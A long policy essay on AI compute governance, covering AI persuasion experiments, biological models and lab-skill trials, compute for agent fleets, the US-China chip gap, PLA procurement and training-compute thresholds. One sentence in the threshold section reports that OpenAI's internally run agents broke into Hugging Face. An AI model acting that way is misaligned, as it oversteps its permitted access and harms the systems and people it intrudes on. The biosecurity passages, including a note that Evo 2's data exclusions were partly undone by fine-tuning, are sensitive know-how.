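By 2026, frontier models were better than expert humans at persuading people in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points further. In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a model raised it by 21.3 pence.

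The models won largely by giving people more information. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. True and false claims were about equally persuasive. If that holds for small models, their tendency to make things up would hardly matter in propaganda, though it makes them poor office assistants.

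Long replies take very little compute. Six replies of 294 words each are about 2,400 tokens, which take about 4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate with an 8-billion-parameter model. Writing the replies for a million such conversations would take one H100 about 27 hours, or 13 days if the model wrote 12 versions of each reply. Running the judge and rereading each conversation would add to this.

In a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the opinion experiments, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

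### Getting people to listen

The participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first 2026 experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday purposes. For some users, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject was relevant.

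After eight weeks, this had moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A more detailed scale showed a small effect. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 percentage points.

The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the covert group had come across the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested topics on the home page. Even then, 40 percent never encountered it. Those who did weren't persuaded much. The median conversation had 54 words about basic income in the covert group, compared with 212 in the open group, and users whose conversations offered more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot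 as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues studied a company that secretly steers its own chatbot. Such a company already has people's attention, while someone with ten V100s and a list of fake accounts has to attract it first. Short posts also persuade less than conversations do. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and the posts in Puri's simulation are even shorter.

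The chatbot's instructions were deliberately cautious, and a real operation might persuade more aggressively or time its messages better. An effect that fades over months could still change the result of a vote held a week later, and Velez and colleagues note that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. But influence campaigns seem to be short of accounts, attention and trust. At the scale Puri studied, compute is so cheap that limiting it would do little to make the campaign harder.

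### Biological models

Two kinds of AI are relevant to biological weapons. General language models can explain the science, help plan work and suggest why an experiment failed. Specialized biological models process sequences and structures directly, for example to predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein. They are generally much smaller than general language models.

Epoch AI's database lists 1,196 biological models released since September 2024, including a few frontier language models. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, so a gaming card could run them. Training compute is known for only a small share of the models and ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. At 40 percent of top speed, one H100 would finish the smallest of these training runs in four minutes, and 1,000 H100s would finish the largest in a month. Epoch AI estimates that the largest biological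 models used about one-hundredth of the training compute of frontier language models.

Evo 2, a model of DNA, is one of the largest biological AI models. It has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about nine trillion DNA letters. At six operations per parameter for each letter, that takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as pre-training the big K2-Horizon model.

A threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed all of these specialized models. The 2023 executive order therefore set a threshold of 10^23, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Some developers had already passed it. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* lists xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from 2023, at six times the threshold. A hundred H100s could reach 10^23 operations in a month, so the rule would have applied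 to well-funded university groups as well as companies.

Even the lower threshold was far above the compute used to train some important models. AlphaFold was trained with 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold, which one H100 could perform in about three days. Developers can also train an existing model further on a narrower task, which takes much less compute than training one from scratch. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database were made this way, including 58 built from ESM-2, a family of protein models.

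The amount and quality of data probably limit these models more than compute does. Epoch AI takes this view, and thinks compute might matter even less for the abilities most open to misuse. Training figures fit this view. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that training compute for the largest protein language models was growing 3.7-fold a year. If that growth had continued from xTrimoPGLM-100B's level in 2023, the largest models would have passed 10^25 FLOP by early 2026, but the highest figures in the new database are around 10^24. Few developers report their compute, though, so some larger models may be missing.

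The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also calls data a critical bottleneck. It reports that specialized tools still outperform large general biological models on particular tasks. Companies increasingly keep their best data private, which could leave the strongest abilities with a few firms even as chips get cheaper. For biology, then, a government may learn more from knowing who holds unusual data than from knowing who has the most chips.

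Published models are easy to obtain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a review in which 61.5 percent of the tools rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. Only 3.2 percent of the models in Epoch AI's database have any documented safeguard, though this is less worrying than it sounds because a great many biological models have no obvious harmful use. Safeguards on open models can also fail. The developers of Evo 2 excluded human-infecting viruses from its training data, but other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the published model further.

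### Skill, materials and testing

The main objection to worrying about compute in biology is that a design on a computer can't harm anyone until someone makes it. That person has to obtain materials, do delicate laboratory work and test whether the result does what the model predicted. Much of the skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and can't easily get it from written instructions.

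The best evidence for the objection is a trial run by the research group Active Site. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete basic tasks of the kind involved in making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

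With only nine successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a success rate with AI about a quarter of the rate without it to one 2.6 times as high. There were also signs that AI helped with individual steps. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps, though this advantage wasn't statistically significant. Among people who stayed to the end, 80 percent of those with AI grew cells, compared with 63 percent of those without. One of the organizers, writing for METR (2026), describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

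Chan and colleagues conclude that AI already helps, but mainly with digital tasks, and that physical work remains a substantial barrier. They cite a 2026 study in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate on digital tasks as novices with only the internet.

Some critics reply that novices are the wrong people to test. Someone with a biology degree can ask better questions and notice a bad answer, and an organized group can combine several people's skills and buy equipment. Chan and colleagues expect such groups to be better than lone amateurs at turning information into action. A state program already has experts, so it may gain less in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter more there. The Active Site trial provides little evidence about any of these cases.

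Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes AI as fundamentally transforming the biological threat, because models shorten work that used to take years of specialized expertise. By contrast, NTI described progress in biological tools up to April 2026 as steady and incremental, and still counted laboratory work as a significant constraint. The two assessments are compatible if AI has sped up the work done on a computer while laboratory work remains slow. Evidence from trials supports that reading, at least for the models tested so far.

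### How long the laboratory barrier will last

Automation could weaken the objection that biology requires hands-on skill. In a project with the company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory, using the results of earlier experiments to plan later ones. NTI's experts point out that such laboratories can automate particular procedures but can't yet do the range of work a human researcher does. They expect systems that design, test and retrain in a continuous loop to arrive within two to five years, and these might remove the need for hands-on skill.

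If that happens, the important computing would still be small in scale, but the laboratory would be large, expensive and run by a company that can check its customers. A government could then watch automated laboratories for much the same reasons Sastry and colleagues gave for watching chips: the laboratories would be few and hard to hide. That advantage would shrink if the equipment became cheap enough to own privately.

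Skill is also only one of several barriers. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what it would mean if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated this result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The exact ratio deserves little weight because it is a judgment about a hypothetical result, but it suggests that the forecasters also saw other obstacles as important, such as materials or the small number of people who want to cause an outbreak. A doubling would still be a very large increase in risk.

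Materials may be the easiest of these barriers to strengthen. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), another RAND study, concludes that export controls can gain time, but that controlling what people need to do harm with AI models matters more in the long run. In biology, that includes custom DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialized companies. A bill that two US senators introduced in February 2026 would require these companies to screen orders and verify their customers' identities, which they now do voluntarily. NTI notes doubts about whether the screening methods in the bill can keep up with AI-designed sequences. Even so, a DNA supplier knows what a customer has ordered, whereas it would be hard to tell from a record of chip use whether a protein model is dangerous.

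## Where large amounts of compute still decide

An attacker who has enough computing power for a break-in or a fraud gains little from having more. Competition between states is often different, because a government with more chips can run more agents, let each one think for longer and train better models than its rivals. If those advantages carry over to military and intelligence work, the low cost of a single run is a poor guide to the balance of power.

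In *Global Compute and National Security*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Egan (2025) accepts that capabilities spread as they get cheaper, but expects whoever has the most compute to stay ahead, partly by running the most experiments. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, including to design the next generation, so an early lead could reinforce itself.

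### A million agents

Suppose a government wants to run a million agents at once on the hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters, each writing 50 tokens a second:

1 million agents × 50 tokens per second × 2 × 40 billion = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s

At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, that takes 10,000 H100s. Over a year, those chips would use about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 17 times the compute used to train the model.

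The real number of chips would be much higher, because the calculation counts only the tokens that agents write. In the Claude Code sessions that SemiAnalysis collected, the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. If the server can reuse 95 percent of the input, it has to process the other 7,100 input tokens as well as the 444 it writes, or 17 tokens for each one written. At that ratio, the fleet needs 170,000 chips.

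Memory requirements lead to a similar figure. With 60 layers and a width of 8,000, the model stores 960,000 numbers for every token in an agent's record. At one byte per number, a record of 142,000 tokens takes up 136 GB, more than an H100 can hold. Even if a newer design cuts that to an eighth, the records of a million agents would fill about 210,000 H100s. The same chips provide both memory and arithmetic, so the fleet needs roughly 200,000 of them. A larger model or longer contexts would raise that number, while agents that spend much of their time waiting for tools would lower it.

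A million agents therefore need a data center that few countries could fill.

### The gap between the United States and China

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate the data center's capacity from satellite images. They identified the cooling units on and around the buildings, calculated how much heat these could remove, and from that worked out how much power the equipment inside could draw. Moving fans and water vapor above the cooling towers helped them tell which buildings were running.

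They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer that the buildings probably contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each with roughly three-quarters of an H100's performance, and 8,000 older chips. Together these match about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to equal or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

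At 200,000 chips per million agents, Horinger could run about 400,000 of the hypothetical agents and Colossus 2 about 5.7 million. If each site could work as a single cluster at 40 percent of top speed, Horinger would need about six months to perform the 5 × 10^26 operations that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4, while Colossus 2 would need 13 days.

China has plenty of electricity, but its chips do less computing per watt. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Cottier and Bye put this generation of chips at 2.5 times the performance of an H100, so the site had the computing power of 250,000 H100s. Horinger, in China, has a third as much computing power and draws 170 megawatts.

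Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute capacity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as NVIDIA. China also has NVIDIA chips, so the gap between the countries is narrower than the gap between the two companies.

Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a sevenfold gap equals about 20 months of growth. Yet Wang puts American AI labs only six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese developers have apparently made up for much of the missing compute with efficient methods, published research and distillation, but these don't give them more chips to run the models they have trained.

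The value of a sevenfold advantage in compute depends on how a country uses it. It could run seven times as many agents of the same quality. It could also give each agent seven times as many tokens, but the gain from that is smaller. In AISI's hacking example, each doubling of the token budget adds a little over five percentage points to the success rate, so a sevenfold increase, which is nearly three doublings, would add about 15 points. A lead in compute is therefore most valuable for work that many agents can divide among themselves.

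### Uses that grow with compute

| Use | What raises the compute needed | What extra compute brings |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | People, messages and cameras | Closer attention to more people |
| Intelligence analysis | Material collected | More material read and compared |
| Automated AI research | Number and size of experiments | Better models and methods |
| Large-scale cyber defense | Systems to protect and frequency of checks | Earlier discovery of weaknesses |
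| A single break-in | Difficulty of the target | Little, once the agent is in |
| Recognition on board a drone | Image size and frames per second | Little, once recognition is reliable |

Surveillance used to be limited by the number of people available to listen and read. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and favors limiting China's compute, warns that the best models could enable "automated repression at scale." A government would need about 23,000 H100s to have the hypothetical model read 10,000 tokens of messages and calls a day from each of a billion people. Having an agent investigate every person every day, at 225,000 tokens each, would take up to 520,000 more.

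A site like Horinger could therefore read everything and use its remaining chips to investigate about one person in nine each day. A smaller model could do the first reading with much less compute. Simpler models also reduce the compute needed for video. If a simple recognition model uses 10 billion operations per frame, it would need 750 H100s to watch a million cameras at 30 frames a second. A general model that describes one image a second from each camera, at 250 tokens per image, would need 50,000.

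Judging by these rough figures, China seems to have enough compute already to monitor its population closely. With less compute, the government would have to monitor more selectively or give up other uses of the same chips. An American lead in compute wouldn't protect anyone in China, because a government doesn't need more chips than a foreign rival to control its own citizens.

Intelligence analysis can also use more compute when there is more material to analyze. More AI agents can compare more satellite images or translate more intercepted calls, but they are limited to what the agency has collected, and someone still has to judge whether a source is lying.

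In research, more compute keeps being useful. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that research agents that make early breakthroughs get better at choosing what to study next, so even a small initial lead in inference capacity could grow into a decisive one. This is plausible, and the largest developers already use agents heavily in their own research. But if leads do grow this way, the gap between developers should be widening, and measurements so far don't clearly show that. In December 2026, AISI found that the gap in hacking ability between closed and open-weight models had stayed about the same. A lead may be hard to extend because rivals can copy some of what the leader learns, and each new discovery may take more experiments than the last.

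Cyber defense needs more compute than a single attack because the defender has to check everything. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy cost $168. If a government ran a test of that size on 100,000 organizations every month, it would pay about $200 million a year. With 400 billion active parameters, the model would need nearly 6,000 H100s running all year. A large country can easily afford this testing, but a small one might have to rely on an ally or a foreign company.

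### Small models at the front

A drone that recognizes vehicles needs very little compute on board. At 10 billion operations per frame and 30 frames a second, it uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s, so one H100 could do the recognition for a thousand drones. In practice each drone carries its own small processor, such as NVIDIA's Jetson.

The processor has to be on board because an enemy can cut the link to a data center. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, from the think tank CSIS, describes how both sides in Ukraine jam radio and satellite signals. Large command posts also reveal their position when they transmit, as Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka did before Ukrainian strikes. Some drones in Ukraine now run their autonomy software on the aircraft. One American developer's system, which it calls a "hivemind," lets several aircraft agree on routes and strikes when communications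 fail.

CSIS describes a more centralized arrangement for American forward units, which send drone video and radar data to nearby command posts that run the algorithms. It recommends making decisions centrally where communication links work and locally where they don't. China has staged large drone swarm demonstrations, but it is unclear how much processing took place on the drones.

Developers still train these small models in data centers, and simulating weapons and sensors can take far more compute than a drone carries. In July 2024, a Chinese military unit requested 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, equal to about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, from a supplier able to provide NVIDIA's V100 or A100 chips. The request was substantial, but far below the scale of training a frontier language model.

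So a lead in large data centers may matter less once fighting starts. They are also targets. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Iran's military has publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the Gulf, including OpenAI's Stargate data center in the United Arab Emirates. Before a war, though, large data centers could help a country design better drones, find weaknesses in an enemy's networks and plan its supplies.

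### What the Chinese military asks for

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its purchase requests, which makes it easier to study than most armed forces. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) draw on thousands of AI-related requests from the three years to April 2026.

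Many of the requests are for commercial language models. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison. Others wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, or to work with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. A unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range that could connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack." The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools in the six months to October 2025.

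According to a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, summarized in *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the PLA has also explored using DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models for software development and AI agents on isolated internal networks. On such a network, no outside company can see what the agents are doing or switch them off. The House report and McFaul and Bresnick both appear to cite the Anhui request, so their evidence partly overlaps.

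The requests for chips are small. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to run a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for research on radar and infrared signatures. At 16 bits per parameter, the Qwen model takes up 64 GB and fits on one of those chips. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in six and a half months. The chips were often part of large orders that included many other products.

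The PLA has continued to buy Nvidia AI chips despite US export controls. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) traced a network of 374 companies and institutions through more than 3,800 military and government records. The Reuters article *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reported that a blacklisted university with close ties to the PLA bought Nvidia's more powerful H200s in October 2026.

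McFaul and Bresnick say their documents can't show how much the PLA uses American chips overall. A request doesn't prove that anything arrived, and the most sensitive purchases are presumably secret. Many of the documents also require Chinese technology. The documents do show that parts of the PLA want American chips and can do some military work with very few of them.

### Whether chip controls affect military AI

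NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China doesn't need NVIDIA's chips to build its military, and that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons. But NVIDIA earns money from sales to China, and the procurement records contradict the idea that the PLA isn't interested. Huang was no longer certain when members of the House questioned him in December 2026, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026).

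A better argument than Huang's that controls miss the military is that a country with hundreds of thousands of AI chips can always spare a few dozen for its army, whether they come from Huawei, a smuggler or a university. The 56 chips that C4ADS counted equal less than a thousandth of Horinger's capacity. CSET concluded that controls based on the buyer's identity are probably insufficient, because American officials can't track so many intermediaries and the PLA often buys finished AI systems from civilian suppliers.

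Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that Chinese developers have responded to scarce compute with better memory management and synthetic data. It also argues that the race is increasingly about putting AI to use across society, where smaller models do well. That seems right for a military that wants translation, image comparison and drone control.

McFaul and Bresnick argue for controls mainly because of their effect on training. The PLA uses models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other civilian companies, which trained many of them on American-designed chips. Slowing these companies down should therefore slow the PLA down too, even if every military unit has all the chips it needs to run the models. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, supports part of this argument. Egan quotes him as saying that money was never the problem and that "bans on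 shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

This argument accounts for the small orders, but it implies only a limited delay. If Chinese models are six to nine months behind, the PLA gets a given capability that much later than an American user could. The PLA could also download an American open-weight model, though its preference for domestic technology may discourage this. A delay of several months could matter in hacking, but it matters less for translating documents or recognizing ships, where a slightly older model is often good enough.

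Export controls have a stronger effect on the number of agents a country can run. A military can borrow sixteen chips from a university, but not 200,000 without being noticed. IFP's *The H20 Problem* and ChinaTalk both argue that inference has become central to AI progress and that controls should cover the chips suited to it. The H20, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, does arithmetic much more slowly than an H100 but has plenty of fast memory. In the fleet calculation, memory limited the number of agents as much as arithmetic did, so a rule based only on arithmetic speed would underrate such a chip.

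In December 2025 the Trump administration made it possible for companies to export H200s to China under license. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that the maximum of 890,000 chips would raise China's total processing power more than 250 percent above the level projected for 2026. Later sales estimates suggest a smaller increase. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026, equal to about 690,000 H100s. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so 890,000 of them would add less than 130 percent to that total. The percentage would be lower once China's other chips are counted, but the exported chips would still be equivalent to eleven Horingers.

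*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that a larger sale of three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A sale of either size would give Chinese companies many more agents, and the United States would have no practical way to keep the PLA from using some of them. It could also leave fewer chips for American buyers. CNAS (2026) found that chip production had become a binding limit on how fast anyone could build.

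When the United States tightened its export controls in 2023, the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won't affect PLA immediately* reported forecasts from two analysts that could both be right. One expected no effect on the PLA's equipment for two or three years. Lennart Heim, a co-author of the 2024 paper on governing compute, expected the controls to affect military work that was "computing intensive," such as training or running frontier models. The two or three years have now passed, and the PLA can still get enough chips for small projects, but China as a whole has far fewer than it would need to match the United States.

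## What existing rules count, and what they miss

Most government rules for advanced AI measure the compute used to train a model or the performance of chips. None of the main rules sets a figure for what an agent can do or how much compute it may use.

| Rule | What it counts | Figure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force |
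| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revoked |
| California's frontier AI law | Training compute, plus revenue for the heavier duties | More than 10^26 FLOP; $500 million a year | In force |
| US chip rule, January 2026 | Performance of each chip | TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s for lenient review | In force |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chips that a data center provides to companies from China and other embargoed countries | More than 12 million TPP | In force, open for comment |
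| China's draft export catalog | Training compute and other tests for models; the user served for agents | Reportedly 10^26 FLOP for models | Draft |
| US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign access to two named models | None | Withdrawn |

Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure used in American chip rules. It is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works with. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

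### Laws that start from training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also impose these duties on the developer of a model below that threshold, for example because of the model's test results or its number of users.

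California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers who train a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

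GPT-6 Astra is almost certainly above both thresholds. Even if its 100,000 chips had been no faster than H100s, they would have passed 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters is below both thresholds, as is nearly every model that fits on a gaming card. A 30-billion-parameter model would reach 10^25 FLOP only if its developer trained it on 56 trillion tokens, almost four times as much text as the K2 Team used to pre-train the big K2-Horizon model.

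*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU Act, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary code, and finds that none of them addresses inference. Ansari is right that inference does not trigger the duties in these rules, but the duties can still cover how a developer uses its model. California's law requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models, and OpenAI's agents were running internally when they broke into Hugging Face. The EU Act also applies, with narrow exceptions, to models that a company uses only in-house, though Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail what this requires of a developer running a model.

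A threshold on training compute puts no duty on people who build agents on someone else's model, even if every model their agents call is far above the threshold. The operator of exploit_agent seems to be in this position, since nothing in Google's account suggests that they trained a model.

### The argument over training thresholds

Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and Hooker (2024) criticizes them in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. They agree that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but disagree about whether it is good enough to use in choosing which models a government examines.

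Heim and Koessler assume that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing, because better data and methods let newer, smaller models beat older, larger ones. The evidence since 2024 supports Hooker. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in October 2023, when Biden signed the order, could be matched three years later with about 4 × 10^24. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it could be matched with 10^23. The models that fall below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable every year.

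A compute threshold still identifies the developers at the frontier, since they use the most compute at any given time. This weaker claim is enough for Heim and Koessler's argument if the goal is to spot new dangers early, but not if it is to keep track of a danger after systems that pose it can be built with less compute.

Another premise is that compute is practical to regulate, for much the same reasons that Sastry and colleagues gave. Hooker objects that compute is harder to count than it seems, because developers train models in stages, build on earlier models and combine several in one product. A figure for one model also leaves out the system around it. This objection is serious for agents, because in Booz Allen's hacking test an inexpensive scaffold made up for much of the difference between models without adding to training compute.

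Heim and Koessler also expect thresholds to be hard to evade, because a developer who cuts training compute usually gives up capability. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that describes four ways to avoid this trade-off. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use more inference compute than is normally efficient. Regulators could address the first three by adding up the compute behind every model that contributed to the new one. They can't do this for inference, which happens after training and may be done by somebody else.

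Ansari writes that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough repeated attempts and longer reasoning. For general use, the evidence on inference scaling supports at most about that hundredfold reduction.

A threshold also spares small developers, who could least afford the paperwork. Assuming an H100 costs $2 per hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, and a company that can pay for this can pay for safety tests too. In 2024, however, Hooker worried that 10^26 was so high that hardly any model in use would qualify. That objection is now out of date, because Grok 4 and its successors exceed the threshold.

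The most important argument is about models that a threshold misclassifies. Heim and Koessler treat a threshold as only an initial filter for choosing which models a government should examine more closely, with tests then determining what the developer has to do. Little is lost if a harmless model is above the threshold, because the tests will show that it is harmless, but a dangerous model below it may never be tested. Hooker thinks nobody can predict well which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody knows where the threshold should be. The tenfold difference between the EU and American thresholds fits that view. The Commission can designate smaller models, which partly solves the problem, but only if someone has noticed the model.

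According to Barnett, compute thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters to train and models below the threshold are not dangerous.

The first condition could fail if a developer uses distributed training to split one run across many small clusters that inspectors don't watch. Barnett lists possible responses, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic such a run would produce. Each makes monitoring more intrusive, and a skilled developer could disguise the traffic. So far the condition mostly holds for the most capable models, such as those that beat Zero Energy.

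The second condition has already failed for some harms. The fraud and propaganda campaigns Puri describes need only models below every general threshold, and specialized biological models are below them too. For hacking, the condition holds less well each time an open-weight developer catches up with less compute. Barnett rates continued progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse, because a government can't make people forget a better method.

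The rule Barnett has in mind, a ban on training above a certain size, is stricter than any in the table. The EU and California require tests and reports but let developers who comply train models of any size. The difference matters because Barnett sees the period before training as the last good chance to intervene. Once a dangerous model exists, no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy, and inspectors would have to watch even small clusters that could run it.

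### Rules that count chips

American export controls apply to hardware. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, made H200 sales to China possible with its January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips under the two limits in the table, officials now decide each application on its merits instead of starting from a presumption of refusal.

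The limit on memory bandwidth is a sensible addition for anyone concerned about agents. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The buyer must control who uses the chips over the internet, for both training and inference. So one American rule mentions inference, but it restricts only who can use the hardware, and an approved user can run any agent.

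The November rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting computing power, according to BIS (2026). BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore lawfully rent them in a third country.

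According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a seller to get a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in, or owned from, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers already doing this have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

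Its stated aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to make it harder for companies from these countries "to train advanced SI models." SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. The threshold of 12 million TPP suits that aim because nobody will train a frontier model on a cluster that slow. It equals about 760 H100s, which at 40 percent of top speed would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26.

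Many agents can run on 760 chips. At 200,000 chips per million agents, the chips could keep about 3,800 of the hypothetical agents working at once. If GPT-6.2 Astra has 400 billion active parameters, they could do enough computation each day for more than 400 attacks like Astra's median attack on Zero Energy. A Chinese customer would not have Astra's weights, so it would have to use an open-weight model.

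Fleets are also easy to divide. The rule adds up chips across several sites only if the sites are "linked data centers," networked to work as one. A training run usually needs such links because its chips constantly exchange updates, but separate agents can run without them. Under the threshold as Morrison Foerster describes it, a company could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centers and run 35,000 agents in total without exceeding the limit at any site. Other export rules on military and blacklisted users would still apply.

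The November rule also formally deleted BIS's export category for model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, had restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The remaining controls mostly cover hardware.

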